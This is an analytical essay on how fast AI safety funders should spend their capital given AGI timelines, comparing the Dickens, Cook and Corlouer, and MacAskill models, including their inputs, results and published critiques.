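Forecasts of this kind often take the form of a log-normal distribution, in which AI is as likely to take more than twice the median time as less than half of it. Dickens uses one in his 2026 model of his own giving, along with a Pareto distribution, which gives more weight to very late dates. He sets the median at seven years. In the Pareto version, AI can't arrive in the first three years. The yearly chance then jumps to 27%, falling to 14% by year six and 8% by year ten. In both versions, he gives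 about 20% of his starting sum in the first year and less each year afterwards.

That is well above the 11% that the safety formula gives for a constant hazard with the same median. Dickens divides his money among the possible arrival dates and spends each share evenly up to its date, rather than calculating which schedule does the most good. The share for a two-year timeline is therefore spent at 50% a year, and short timelines dominate the early spending. He advises recalculating before each donation, because each year without the singularity changes the distribution of the time remaining, unless the hazard is constant.

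### When money keeps some of its value

So far we have assumed that AI's arrival makes the fund worthless. Dasgupta and Stiglitz modeled a resource that can keep some of its value after an invention arrives. Its price rises each year by the return plus the hazard rate times the share of the resource's value that the invention would destroy. The price therefore rises by the return plus the full hazard rate if the invention would make the resource worthless, and by the return alone if the resource would keep all its value.

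The same correction works for a safety fund. Let k be the good that a leftover dollar does after arrival, as a share of the good it would have done just before. If k is constant, the formula becomes:

rate = (h(1 − k) − 0.3r)/0.7

With a ten-year median, the best rate is 6.9% when k is zero, 4.4% when k is a quarter, 2.0% when k is a half, and zero when k is about 0.7. The best rate is the same for a ten-year median if money keeps half its value as for a twenty-year median if money keeps none. So a disagreement about what money will be worth after AI arrives can matter as much as a ten-year disagreement about when it arrives.

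There are economic reasons to think k might not be zero. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect AI labour to be divided according to wealth, so saving before arrival earns them a share of that labour as well as the ordinary return. The model assumes the economy grows by 30% a year after arrival, and interest rates settle at about 35%, which would double money in less than two and a half years. These results are about private savers, though, and a safety funder gains from such growth only if it still has something useful to fund.

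### When early arrival finds less work done

The simple formula assumes that a given piece of research adds as much to the chance of success whether AI comes in 2028 or 2048. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that it adds more if AI comes early. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it tends to rise with the logarithm of the total effort, so each extra unit of work adds less as the total grows. The total will be smaller if AI comes early, because other people won't have had decades to do more research.

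Cotton-Barratt put numbers on this by comparing work aimed at AI within 20 years with work aimed at AI 20 to 70 years away. The value of the first relative to the second is the product of three ratios. He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate them, and the medians were:

- 0.22 for how likely early arrival was compared with late arrival,
- 1.5 for how relevant present work would be, since people have a better idea of what will help in the near future,
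- 10 for how much more work the late problem would receive in total.

The product is about 3.3, so work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as work on the late one, even though the researchers thought early arrival was much less likely.

The individual estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest ones together gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. A second version of the model, in which work done now attracts more work later, reverses the result and makes the late problem about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two versions. The first version gives funders a reason to spend somewhat faster than the simple formula implies, and the second gives them a reason to put some of that money into training people and building the field.

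### Dickens's model over two centuries

Many people find it obvious that shorter AI timelines call for faster spending. Dickens (2021) distrusted this intuition because people are bad at reasoning about compound growth, so *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* tests it with a model.

In the model, all AI safety donors act as one. Every decade for two hundred years, they choose how much of their capital to spend on research, and they invest the rest. AGI arrives at an unknown date, and making it safe takes an unknown amount of research. Both unknowns follow log-normal distributions. If the donors have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, they receive a benefit equal to the logarithm of the capital they have left. Otherwise, everyone dies and the benefit is zero.

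| Median arrival | Dickens's best spending rate | Constant-hazard formula, r = 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% | 6.9% |
| About 30 years | A peak of about 3% a year near the median date, then less | 0.3% |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year | No spending |

The direction matches intuition, but the levels need more care, and the 5% in the first row is the easiest to misread. Dickens converts 30% of capital per decade to 3% a year by dividing by ten. By the same method, 5% a year means spending half the capital in a decade. A fund that spends a fixed share of its remaining capital each year would need a rate of 6.7% to spend half in that time. That rate is very close to the constant-hazard figure, but the match is partly luck because the two models differ in many ways.

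The model also has only one spending decision per decade, so it can't distinguish a plan for a median AI arrival time of three years from a plan for nine years, which is what a funder with short timelines most wants to know. Dickens chose decades because yearly decisions would have given his software too many variables to handle.

The drop to 1–2% after the first decade comes from the log-normal timeline. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, it is probably further off than it seemed, as in the example with the dangerous years.

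The spending levels depend most on the assumed value of leftover money. Every dollar spent on research reduces the reward for success, so the donors hold back. How far they hold back depends on the arbitrary choice of unit for counting money, because the reward is based on the logarithm of what is left. Suppose the donors have $1 billion and consider spending half of it. This cuts the reward for survival by 10% if money is counted in millions of dollars, but by only 3% if it is counted in single dollars. With the second unit, the donors should therefore be willing to spend the money for a much smaller improvement in the odds of survival.

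William Kiely raised a more basic objection in the comments. He argued that if friendly AGI secures a future of astronomical value, how much money the donors have left when it arrives hardly matters, so they should maximise the chance that it is friendly. Dickens answered that an earlier draft had maximised that chance. In that draft, shorter timelines still meant faster spending, but the rates were much higher. With short timelines and low investment returns, the donors would spend a little each decade and then all the rest at once, usually in or just before the decade of greatest risk.

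He added the value of leftover money because he thought the first version made the question too easy. If money can buy only safety research, donors should obviously buy a lot of it. Adding it is a sensible way to test whether timelines matter, because the answer holds even under an assumption that works against it. But it is a poor way to choose a spending rate, and Kiely's version better matches the situation of a funder that has already set the money aside for AI safety.

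The earlier draft suddenly spends everything for a different reason. Dickens assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so $10 billion spent in one decade buys as much as $1 billion in each of ten decades, and there is no penalty for rushing. Under the x^0.3 curve, returns diminish steeply as more is spent at once, so the formula spreads spending over the years even at a three-year median.

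Another commenter, Alex HT, asked whether the model would work for people instead of money, since the field seemed to lack researchers more than funds. Dickens tried it, replacing investment with training. He assumed that the field had 1% of the researchers it needed, that training increased their number by 20% a year, and that the median estimate for AI's arrival was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to spend all labour on training until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research.

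This is a reason for researchers to wait but for funders to spend now, because training costs money. If a dollar spent on training increases the field's capacity by 20% a year while a dollar in the stock market grows by 7%, a patient funder does better by spending the dollar on training than by investing it.

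## What spending rates does the most detailed model of AI safety funding recommend?

Using a detailed model published in October 2022, Cook and Corlouer concluded that AI safety funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3%. Their model separates research from influence, whereas the formula for a constant hazard rate treats safety work as a single quantity that grows with spending. It also lets prices and growth rates change over the years, and has about 40 inputs, compared with six in Dickens's 2021 model.

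The 3% is a rough figure. Coefficient Giving spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021 and had about $17.8 billion for all its causes. Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of that was meant for AI risk. A sixth would make the spending rate just under 3%, and a larger share would make it lower.

### Money, research and influence

The model has a single funder, who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. This funder has three stocks. M is money, in millions of dollars. R is research, which includes safety knowledge, trained researchers and AI systems known to be safe. I is influence over how companies develop AGI, which can come from personal contacts or from laws. Each year the funder spends x_R on research and x_I on influence, and invests the rest. With the standard inputs, the stocks change like this:

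yearly change in M = r(t) × M − x_R − x_I

yearly change in R = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

yearly change in I = x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 × c(t) − 0.25 × I

Returns diminish faster for influence because its exponent is lower. Doubling a year's spending adds 15% to that year's new influence, compared with 23% for research. The last term in each line is decay. Research takes 23 years to lose half its value as it goes out of date, while influence halves in 2.8 years because the companies a funder has influence over may fall behind their rivals.

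The formula for influence has two more terms. The first, I^0.3, means that influence makes more influence easier to get, since people listen to those they already trust. The second, the competition factor c(t), is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook and Corlouer put it at 0.9 in 2017 and 0.6 in 2022, and expect it to fall eventually to 0.02 as other groups compete to shape AI. A unit of influence would then cost fifty times as much as in 2015.

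Research and influence combine into one number, S, called preparedness:

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

Under this formula, a balance of research and influence gives more preparedness than the same total of research alone. Twenty units of each give a preparedness of 20, but forty units of research with no influence give only about 7. The idea is that making AGI safe is mainly a technical problem, but a solution is of little use if AI developers ignore it.

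If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance of success is an S-shaped function of it:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. Far below S₀, each extra unit of preparedness adds more than the last. Above S₀, each adds less. (The published appendix prints this formula without its fraction, which would let the chance exceed 100%.)

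The funder then chooses the spending schedule that maximises U, the discounted chance of success, averaged over every date on which AGI might arrive:

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−δt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, taken from a log-normal timeline, and δ is the discount rate. Unlike in Dickens's 2021 model, money left over after AGI arrives has no value.

### How the computer finds the best schedule

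The funder has to choose two amounts for every moment until 2100, which gives too many combinations to try. Optimal control, a branch of mathematics, makes the problem manageable by giving each stock (money, research and influence) a value at each moment, equal to how much one more unit of it at that time would add to U. The best schedule has to meet three conditions.

1. At every moment, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and a dollar left invested all add the same amount to U. Otherwise the funder could do better by moving a dollar.
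2. The value of a dollar falls over time at the rate of return, because a dollar held earlier would have grown in the meantime. The value of a unit of research falls as there is less and less chance that AGI is still to come.
3. At the end, no money is left, and further research and influence are worth nothing.

The computer is given the stocks at the start and their values at the end. It tries a whole schedule, checks whether both ends fit, and adjusts the schedule until they do. If the value of research falls only because AI may arrive at any time, with a constant hazard h, these conditions reduce to the rule that spending should grow by (r − h)/0.7 a year.

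### The inputs

| Input | Standard value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capital for AI safety | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
| Growth of capital in 2022 | 20% a year | 5–40% |
| Eventual growth of capital | 8.5% a year | 3–15% |
| Discount rate | 2% a year | 0.5–5% |
| Exponent for research spending | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Exponent for influence spending | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 |
| Yearly decay of research | 3% | 1–20% |
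| Eventual influence per dollar (2015 = 1) | 0.02 | 0.001–0.1 |

Cook made the estimates, and he says he spent only about five minutes on some of them. Most of the ranges are wide, and the top of the range for capital is fifteen times the bottom.

The growth rate in the model starts at 20% and falls to about 10% within ten years, so the $4 billion would roughly triple by 2030 if the funder spent nothing. The rate is much higher than the stock market's because it includes money from new donors. Cook and Corlouer based it on how quickly the wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement had grown since 2015.

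### Rates for nine combinations of timeline and difficulty

Cook and Corlouer ran the model with median AGI dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and with three levels of difficulty. They defined each level by the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 and by the steepness of the curve. The other columns in this table follow from those two numbers.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Extra preparedness needed for an even chance | Gain from the next unit in 2022 | Gain from a unit halfway up the curve |
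|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 5.5 units | 3.8 points | 5 points |
| Medium | 10% | 22 units | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Hard | 4% | 64 units | 0.2 points | 1.3 points |

The hard problem needs about twelve times as much extra preparedness as the easy one. The first units of preparedness also do very little. In the hard case, a unit added halfway up the curve is worth more than six times as much as one added in 2022.

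The best spending rates, averaged over 2022 to 2030, are:

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Two cells contain ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different figures in different places. For a hard problem and a 2050 median, they give "about 5%", "around 6.5%" and 9%, all above the 3% that funders were spending. The money divides about equally between research and influence in every case.

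The recommended spending rate is higher when AGI is expected sooner, at every level of difficulty. A harder problem raises the recommended rate if the median arrival date is 2030, but lowers it if the median is 2040 or 2050. This is because a funder with a hard problem starts on the flat part of the S-curve, where small amounts of work hardly help, and needs a great deal of work to reach the steep part. It can let its money grow and fund that work later if AGI is decades away, but has to fund it immediately if AGI is eight years away.

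For the same reason, a richer funder should spend a larger share of its capital. The model's best spending rate is much higher for a funder with ten times the money, because that funder can reach the steep part of the curve immediately. A funder with a tenth of the money does better by saving.

These rates are well above those from the constant-hazard formula. With an 8.5% return and a 2% discount rate, the formula gives about 12% for an eight-year median, 5% for an eighteen-year median and 3% for a twenty-eight-year median. The medium-difficulty rates are between two and a half and almost four times as high.

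The rising price of influence probably accounts for part of the gap. Between 2017 and 2022, the assumed influence per dollar fell by about 8% a year. If a funder waits a year and its influence budget grows by 8.5%, the larger budget buys less than 2% more influence, while competition reduces its influence by 8%. Even at the early growth rate of 20%, waiting would add less than 4%. The formula includes neither this rising price nor an S-curve. Near the top of the curve, more money barely improves a funder's chances, so the funder has less reason to save.

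### How much the better schedule gains

Cook and Corlouer compare each schedule with a funder that spends 2% of its capital on research and 2% on influence every year forever. They chose 4% as a generous projection of what funders were doing. The best schedule increases the discounted chance of success by:

| Median AGI date | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37.6% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
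| 2040 | 18.4% | 14.9% | 5.9% |
| 2050 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 1.6% |

These are relative gains, so a 15% improvement would raise a 30% chance of success to 34.5%. They are also minimums, since the computer may not have found the best schedule.

The text accompanying these figures gives larger gains than the table does. It puts the gain at "15% to 50%" in one place and "18% to 40%" in another, but only three of the nine cases in the table reach 15% and none reaches 40%. For medium difficulty and a 2040 median, the text gives "around 30%", about twice the table's 14.9%. The table is the better guide because it has a separate result for each case.

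Cook and Corlouer calculated that 10% more capital improves the discounted chance of success by 4.7%, and 50% more improves it by 21.8%. The 15% gain from better timing is therefore worth about as much as a third more capital, or well over $1 billion for this funder.

The best schedule is usually 5% to 15% better than the default strategy of spending exactly what the capital earns. The largest gain, 15%, comes with a hard problem and a 2030 median. In that case the best schedule is only 12.3% better than spending 4% a year, so the default does slightly worse than spending 4%. This is odd, because the default spends between 8.5% and 20% a year, which is much closer to the best rate of 35%. An S-curve could produce this result, since a funder far down the curve may do better by concentrating its money on early or late arrival than by spreading it between them. An error in one of the figures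 would explain it just as well.

### When to bet on a date that seems unlikely

A funder that thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2030 may still have good reason to save its money if nothing it can do by then would help much but decades of work would. Cook and Corlouer found an example in which the chance of success starts at 0.1%, the discount rate is 0.5%, and research can largely take the place of influence. With their curve, the next unit of preparedness adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success, while a unit halfway up the curve adds 2.5 points. This funder can do almost all of its good in futures where AGI comes late, so it plans for those.

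In most cases, the model recommends against betting on late AGI when early AGI is likely. The bet makes sense only if the steep part of the curve is out of reach by 2030 but within reach in the following decades, and if influence either stays fairly cheap or does not matter much. If the funder could never reach the steep part, it would have no reason to save for it.

The opposite bet is to spend quickly even though AGI is probably far off. In Cook and Corlouer's example, the median forecast for AGI is 2050, the problem has medium difficulty, and research is a poor substitute for influence. If influence is about to become very expensive, or decays very fast, the funder has a good chance of success only in the next few years. Cook and Corlouer think this bet deserves more study, since a funder can make it only while influence is cheap.

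Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* approaches the same question by separating how likely AGI is to arrive on a given date from how much a strategy would achieve if it did. It accepts that early AGI would leave less time for others to work on the problem and would carry a higher risk of AI takeover. But a later date gives the field more time to increase its resources and improve its understanding. The paper also considers how good the future would be if takeover were avoided, which may depend on when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out this difference, because it counts every success equally apart from the 2% discount.

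### A warning shortly before AGI

Funders might learn that AGI is close, which Cook and Corlouer call a "fire alarm". In their model, the funder learns exactly how far away AGI is and can spend a fixed share of its remaining money in that time. Their best guess is that the funder gets six months' notice and can spend 10% of the money. The rest may be tied up in investments, or the funder may hold it back because it suspects a false alarm.

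They expect money to achieve much less in this warning period, so they lower the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05 for research and from 0.2 to 0.1 for influence. The most useful work would probably happen inside a few secure labs, and people may care less about pay if they think AGI is months away. But funders would know much better what AGI looked like, and some people would be more willing to listen.

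This is nearly the opposite of MacAskill's view that money will buy far more once AI can do the work. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* is closer to Cook and Corlouer's position, because it argues for spending while people still have some power over what happens.

The nine main cases leave the warning out. Adding six months' notice makes the discounted chance of success 36% higher, and adding a full year in which the funder can spend 20% of its money makes it 56% higher. The warning also makes it best to spend faster beforehand, which is surprising because it would seem to be a reason to keep more money in reserve.

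The low exponents probably explain this. If a funder with $4 billion spends 10% of it over six months and gives half of that to research, research receives funding at a rate of $400 million a year. With an exponent of 0.05, that produces only 35% more research than $1 million a year would. So the amount of extra work the funder gets from the warning period barely depends on how much it has saved. Existing research makes that work more productive, which is a reason to do more research early.

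Trammell found a mistake in this part of the model. The size and even the direction of the effect of changing the exponent depend on the unit of money, which should make no difference. If research spending is $100 million a year and is measured in millions, 100^0.3 is 4.0 and 100^0.05 is 1.3, so money does about a third as much after the warning as before. Measured in billions, 0.1^0.3 is 0.50 and 0.1^0.05 is 0.89, so the same money does nearly twice as much after the warning.

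Cook accepted the criticism and suggested keeping the original exponent and multiplying the result by a constant instead. He noted that the problem doesn't affect the nine main results, which have no warning period. But the 36% and 56% gains are too unreliable to use, because they depend on the faulty method and Cook later wrote that he hadn't recalculated them.

### Why uncertainty lowers the answer to 4–6%

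The nine cases treat every input as known. In November 2022, Cook ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew random values for nearly all the inputs and averaged how well each spending rule did across the draws. According to Cook and Corlouer's appendix, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and about 6% afterwards.

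That range is far below 35%, and it includes the 4% rate given as the example of spending too slowly. There are several reasons for the difference.

A fixed rate has to work for every year. The averages of 25% to 35% apply only until 2030, and a fund that kept spending at that pace would soon have very little left.

A fixed rate also has to work for every timeline. If a funder thinks the median time until AI arrives is equally likely to be five years or twenty, with a constant hazard either way, then with a 7% return, a 2% discount rate and an exponent of 0.3, the best rate is 20% for the five-year median and 5% for the twenty-year median. The best single rate is only 6.3%, well below the midpoint of 12%. Running short of money if AI is far away does more damage than starting slowly if AI is near, because the fund has many more years of useful work to do when AI is far away.

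A funder in this position that can change its rate should start at 8.6% and move gradually towards 5%, because each year without AI makes the longer wait more likely. Cook's plan with two rates also starts higher and then falls. The fixed rate is therefore low partly because the funder cannot adjust it in response to new evidence, and 8% until 2030 was the more useful advice in 2022.

The simulation also included a warning period, which gives saved money an extra use. Cook thought the best spending rates would have been higher without this period. The exponents were the same before and after the warning this time, so Trammell's objection about units doesn't apply. Cook also warned that he had used few samples.

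Even so, the Monte Carlo results are a better basis for a policy than any of the nine cases, because no funder knows the inputs. They still support raising the spending rate above its 2022 level, but by a factor of roughly two or three rather than ten.

### A second model, for people as well as money

Cook and Corlouer also built an alternate model in which the funder has a stock of capacity, which includes money, people, skills, trust and lasting knowledge. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%. The funder can use some of it for direct work, such as putting safety ideas into practice in current AI systems or asking policymakers for favours. They call this "crunching". Direct work has the same exponent of 0.3, but it loses about 40% of its value within a year, so work done long before AGI is mostly wasted.

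Under the model, a funder whose median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050 should use no more than about 3% of its capacity a year on direct work in the near future, and one whose median is 2030 should use 5% to 10%. Use peaks after the most likely year for AGI because capacity grows very fast. As long as capacity grows faster than the chance of AGI declines, a later effort can be so much larger that it is worth the risk of being too late. One commenter considered the late peak reason enough to doubt the model.

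Cook and Corlouer say this model supports their main conclusion, but the support is weak. A rate of 3% is no higher than what funders were already spending. The two models agree only if the funder pays for training and hiring and counts that as building capacity. That assumption is reasonable, but the result doesn't include it. The model is more useful to a research team deciding how to divide its time between training and urgent work.

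The result is also sensitive to the chance of AGI in the next few years. In a log-normal timeline, the probability of AGI starts at zero, so the chance of AGI in the immediate future is very small. A funder who thinks AGI could arrive next year should do more direct work now than this model's result.

### What the main model leaves out

Cook and Corlouer regard the omission of outside research as their model's biggest weakness, particularly for long timelines. In the model, preparedness comes only from the funder's own spending, and safety work by universities, governments and AI companies is left out. They argue that this does no harm if outsiders do little, and that the funder's schedule hardly matters if outsiders do a lot. The cases in between matter more. If outside work will grow steadily, the funder's money matters most before that growth, which is a reason to spend early. Peter McCluskey,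 commenting on Dickens's 2026 model, says his donations depend heavily on his expectation that other people will give more later.

Outside spending could in principle become enormous. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* estimates what society as a whole should pay. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the model's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States that is about $300 billion a year, or 75 times the entire capital of Cook and Corlouer's funder. If governments spent anything like that, it would matter much less whether philanthropists spent 5% or 15% of their money.

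In the model, spending also doesn't affect when AGI arrives, although some funders pay for policy work that aims to slow AI development. Cook and Corlouer think funders have too little power over near-term AGI arrival for this to change the recommended spending much. If they are wrong, the funder should spend more on influence. AI progress doesn't make safety research cheaper in the main model either. If AI tools greatly speed up research before AGI arrives, a funder has a reason to save some money to spend on them.

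In the model, the returns to spending stay the same forever and don't depend on what the funder spent the year before. With $4 billion, the funder could go from $120 million a year (3%) to $1.2 billion (30%) overnight. The exponent reduces the benefit, since ten times the research spending buys only twice as much research, but the funder loses nothing from the change itself. In reality, funders have to find grantmakers and grantees have to hire. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that funders lacked staff to assess proposals and that money spent on new projects could improve later returns. That could justify starting to grow early, but it also makes a jump to 30% unrealistic.

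A commenter raised a related worry that much faster spending could do harm by giving the community a reputation for wasting money. Funders may also have already paid for every project they thought worthwhile. In the model, however, more spending always buys something useful, because the curve x^0.3 always rises.

The solver can also miss the best schedule by settling on one that beats only similar schedules. The best spending rate rises if research gets cheaper as it accumulates, which is natural, but it also rises if research gets more expensive, and this second result is unexplained. Cook and Corlouer planned to look into it later. Until someone does, it is hard to know whether it reflects something true about research or a fault in the calculation.

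Trammell also objected more broadly that looking for the best spending schedule makes sense for a funder who controls all the money, but a funder with only part of it must also consider how the others will react, as in his own model of patient and impatient funders. He thought the approach was broadly right if one funder dominated, but that the model had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. Cook replied that treating AI safety funders as one big funder was a fair approximation because they share a goal.

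For a small donor, it is more useful to know whether the community as a whole is spending too little than to know the best rate for the community. If it is spending too little, the donor should give sooner. Cook (2022) makes this argument in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*. He thought spending at the time was too slow even for medium timelines.

### Which inputs are out of date

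The timelines have changed most. Cook and Corlouer quoted a median of 2040 from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Kokotajlo's early-2026 median is much earlier, mid-2028, though for a narrower milestone. Even the 2030 column is out of date, because it describes a funder in 2022 with eight years to go. At the end of 2026, a funder with the same median has about four years left. Under the constant-hazard formula, with an 8.5% return and a 2% discount rate, going from eight years to four doubles the best spending rate from 12% to 24%.

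The capital estimate was out of date within three weeks. It started from $32.3 billion of wealth among donors in the effective altruism movement, including $17 billion held by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. Without his fortune, the same method gives about $2.3 billion for AI safety instead of at least $4 billion.

Replacing the $32.3 billion estimate with $15.3 billion also lowers the growth rate, which matters more. The movement had about $10 billion in 2015, so growth to $32.3 billion by mid-2022 is close to 20% a year, while growth to $15.3 billion is only about 6%. In this model, the smaller total and the slower growth both lower the best spending rate. When Cook and Corlouer tried 5% growth, they still found that funders should spend at a higher rate than they were, and at a higher rate than their money was growing.

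Money from new donors has since had the opposite effect. The model assumes that capital grows smoothly and in proportion to its current size, but real fortunes arrive in large lumps. Cook and Corlouer tried adding outside money to the model and doubted that it would change the results much. *We need unhobbled donors*, however, argues that new funders may not be ready to give before the critical period, so existing donors should give early. A funder who counts promised fortunes as capital today would overestimate what anyone can spend in the next two years.

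There is no good measure of how the price of influence has changed. If the price is still climbing, then under the model it is better to spend quickly. If most of the increase has already happened, the funder has missed the chance to buy influence cheaply and has less reason to rush.

Nobody seems to have published a run of the full model with current inputs. Cook reran it in December 2022, with median AI arrival dates of 2027 and 2039, to find out how much accurate timelines are worth. He expected the effects to be smaller but in the same direction if he allowed for uncertainty in the other inputs. Dickens's 2026 calculation is more recent but much simpler, and leaves out influence and the S-curve.

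## Should money be saved until AI can do the work itself?

In Cook and Corlouer's standard case, a fund's capital grows by at most 20% a year and money has no value once AGI arrives. William MacAskill thinks both assumptions are wrong for a large donor who expects transformative AI soon. He argued this in the podcast with Tom Davidson, which Forethought released in July 2026 and described as an informal discussion of early-stage research.

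MacAskill expects such a donor to earn very high returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original investment, because the market doesn't seem to have priced in what AI will do. He would then spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion, when a donor could buy AI labour instead of waiting for charities to hire.

A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) similarly predicted that very small groups would create entire think tanks and research centres by directing AIs, with roughly ten times their present productivity. But it noted that there is no simple way to measure who is good at directing AIs. Donors would still have to choose whom to fund, so AI labour would relieve the shortage of staff but not necessarily the shortage of good grantmakers.

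MacAskill and Davidson also expect prices to shift in donors' favour. When AI makes intellectual work cheap, people who adapt faster than large institutions may for a time find "crazy philanthropic bargains". A donor could fund AI systems to research biodefence, information security, interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI systems) or neglected subjects such as population ethics.

He makes some exceptions, including for small donors, for whom the case for waiting is much weaker. The video version of the conversation, listed in Forethought's *Follow our research*, limits the question of saving to "large donors". The case is probably weaker for small donors because they can put all their money into the best opportunities available today, while very large donors soon exhaust them.

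MacAskill would also spend now on anything that lets a donor give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. He thinks this will often do more good than ordinary donations or investing. One candidate is work on AI tools for better judgement and coordination. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt recommend this work in a paper summarised in Forethought's *Our research*, and suggest collecting the data such tools need and securing computing power to develop them.

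His own main doubt is that learning to give money away well may require a long series of real attempts, each building on the last, and AI labour cannot speed up the world's response to a grant. If it takes a year to see whether a new organisation works, a donor can learn from at most three rounds of grants in three years.

### What a tenfold return does to the best spending rate

High returns can justify saving even if money is useless after AI arrives. The constant-hazard formula for safety work was:

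rate = (h − 0.3r)/0.7

With a three-year median, h is 23.1%. A tenfold return over three years means continuous growth of ln 10 / 3, or about 77% a year. The best spending rate is then (0.231 − 0.230)/0.7, or about 0.1%, compared with 30% at an ordinary 7% return. At a hundredfold return the best rate is negative, so waiting another year is always better.

Saving until the median date for AI's arrival breaks even if the money grows tenfold by then. Ten times the money buys about twice as much research, because 10^0.3 is about 2. But there is an even chance that AI arrives before the median date and makes the money useless, which halves the expected benefit and cancels the doubling. The break-even return is tenfold whatever the median date is.

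If money keeps half its value after AI arrives, a much smaller return is enough to justify saving. The second column below uses the earlier correction for leftover money.

| Growth of investments over three years | Best rate if money is useless after arrival | Best rate if money keeps half its value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times (7% a year) | 30% | 14% |
| 2 times | 23% | 7% |
| 3 times | 17% | 1% |
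| 5 times | 10% | Waiting is always better |
| 10 times | 0.1% | Waiting is always better |

The break-even return depends heavily on the exponent of 0.3. If the exponent is 0.6, a return of just over threefold by the median date is enough to justify spending nothing, but if it is 0.1, the return has to be about a thousandfold.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the growth never stops. At 77% a year, money would grow more than 2,000-fold in ten years, and no large company can grow that much. MacAskill argues that the market has underestimated AI. But an underpriced share earns its exceptional return only once, when other investors correct the mistake.

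Suppose instead that investments rise tenfold over three years and then earn 7% a year, while the median time until AI arrives stays at three years throughout. The best starting rate is then 16%. A $1 billion fund would initially spend at a rate of $158 million a year and raise that rate about tenfold by the end of the boom. If AI hadn't arrived by then, the fund would have spent $1.8 billion and still have $5.3 billion. So a temporary boom roughly halves the best starting rate, from 30% to 16%, but doesn't justify spending almost nothing.

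The calculation also assumes that investments do well in futures where AI hasn't arrived yet. Part of a tenfold return may come only as AI arrives, which is too late for a donor who wants to pay for preparation.

### Has the market already priced in fast AI progress?

If investors already expect what MacAskill expects, AI shares will earn no more than other investments of similar risk. A commenter on Manifund's reply to MacAskill made this point, despite owning as many AI shares as possible. The commenter thought it was a mistake to treat the shares' future returns as known, because if Nvidia were sure to keep rising, more people would already have bought it.

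Manifund answered that donors who invested in companies such as Nvidia and Anthropic in the last couple of years have done very well and could easily beat the stock market again without finding more unusual investments. Those gains are evidence that the market was wrong before, but a donor can't tell from them whether it is still wrong at today's higher prices.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen also suspected that major safety funders already have a lot of money invested in AI.

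The risk of a crash raises the best spending rate by more than the lower average return alone would, because with diminishing returns a large loss does more harm than an equally large gain does good. Suppose that every three years, invested money either grows tenfold or falls by 80%, with equal probability. The average result is about fivefold growth, and the table gives a best rate of 10% when that growth is certain. With the risk included, the best rate is about 20%. If the chance of a fall is only 10%, the best rate is about 3.5%, compared with almost zero when the tenfold rise is certain.

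Another of Chen's respondents wondered whether a crash would matter much, because funding might be worth far less in a world where AI had stalled. But a stall would also give a safety fund many more years of work to pay for, and a fund that held only AI shares would have lost most of its money. A fund can reduce this risk by keeping some money in other investments, though it would then earn less if AI does take off.

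### Other donors own the same shares

The main argument in Manifund's August 2026 reply is about the money that other donors will give later. Many of these future donors work at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and have promised to give away shares they can't yet sell. If AI shares rise tenfold, the value of their donations will too.

Manifund gives the example of a donor whose $1 billion would make up half of this year's philanthropic funding. The donor instead waits until the money grows to $10 billion. By then, the $100 billion a year that other donors were waiting to give has also grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year, so the donor's share has fallen from 50% to 1%. If influence is proportional to a donor's share of all giving, waiting has reduced the donor's influence by 98%.

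That measure of influence weighs heavily against waiting. If the good done by total yearly spending follows the x^0.3 curve instead, giving now does about ten times as much good as waiting, rather than fifty times. The advantage is still large, even before accounting for the chance that AI arrives before the saved money is spent.

Most of the effect in this example comes from the arrival of new donors. Without them, if the $1 billion that other people already give also grew tenfold, the donor's share would stay at 50%. On the x^0.3 curve, the donor's contribution would do twice as much good as before.

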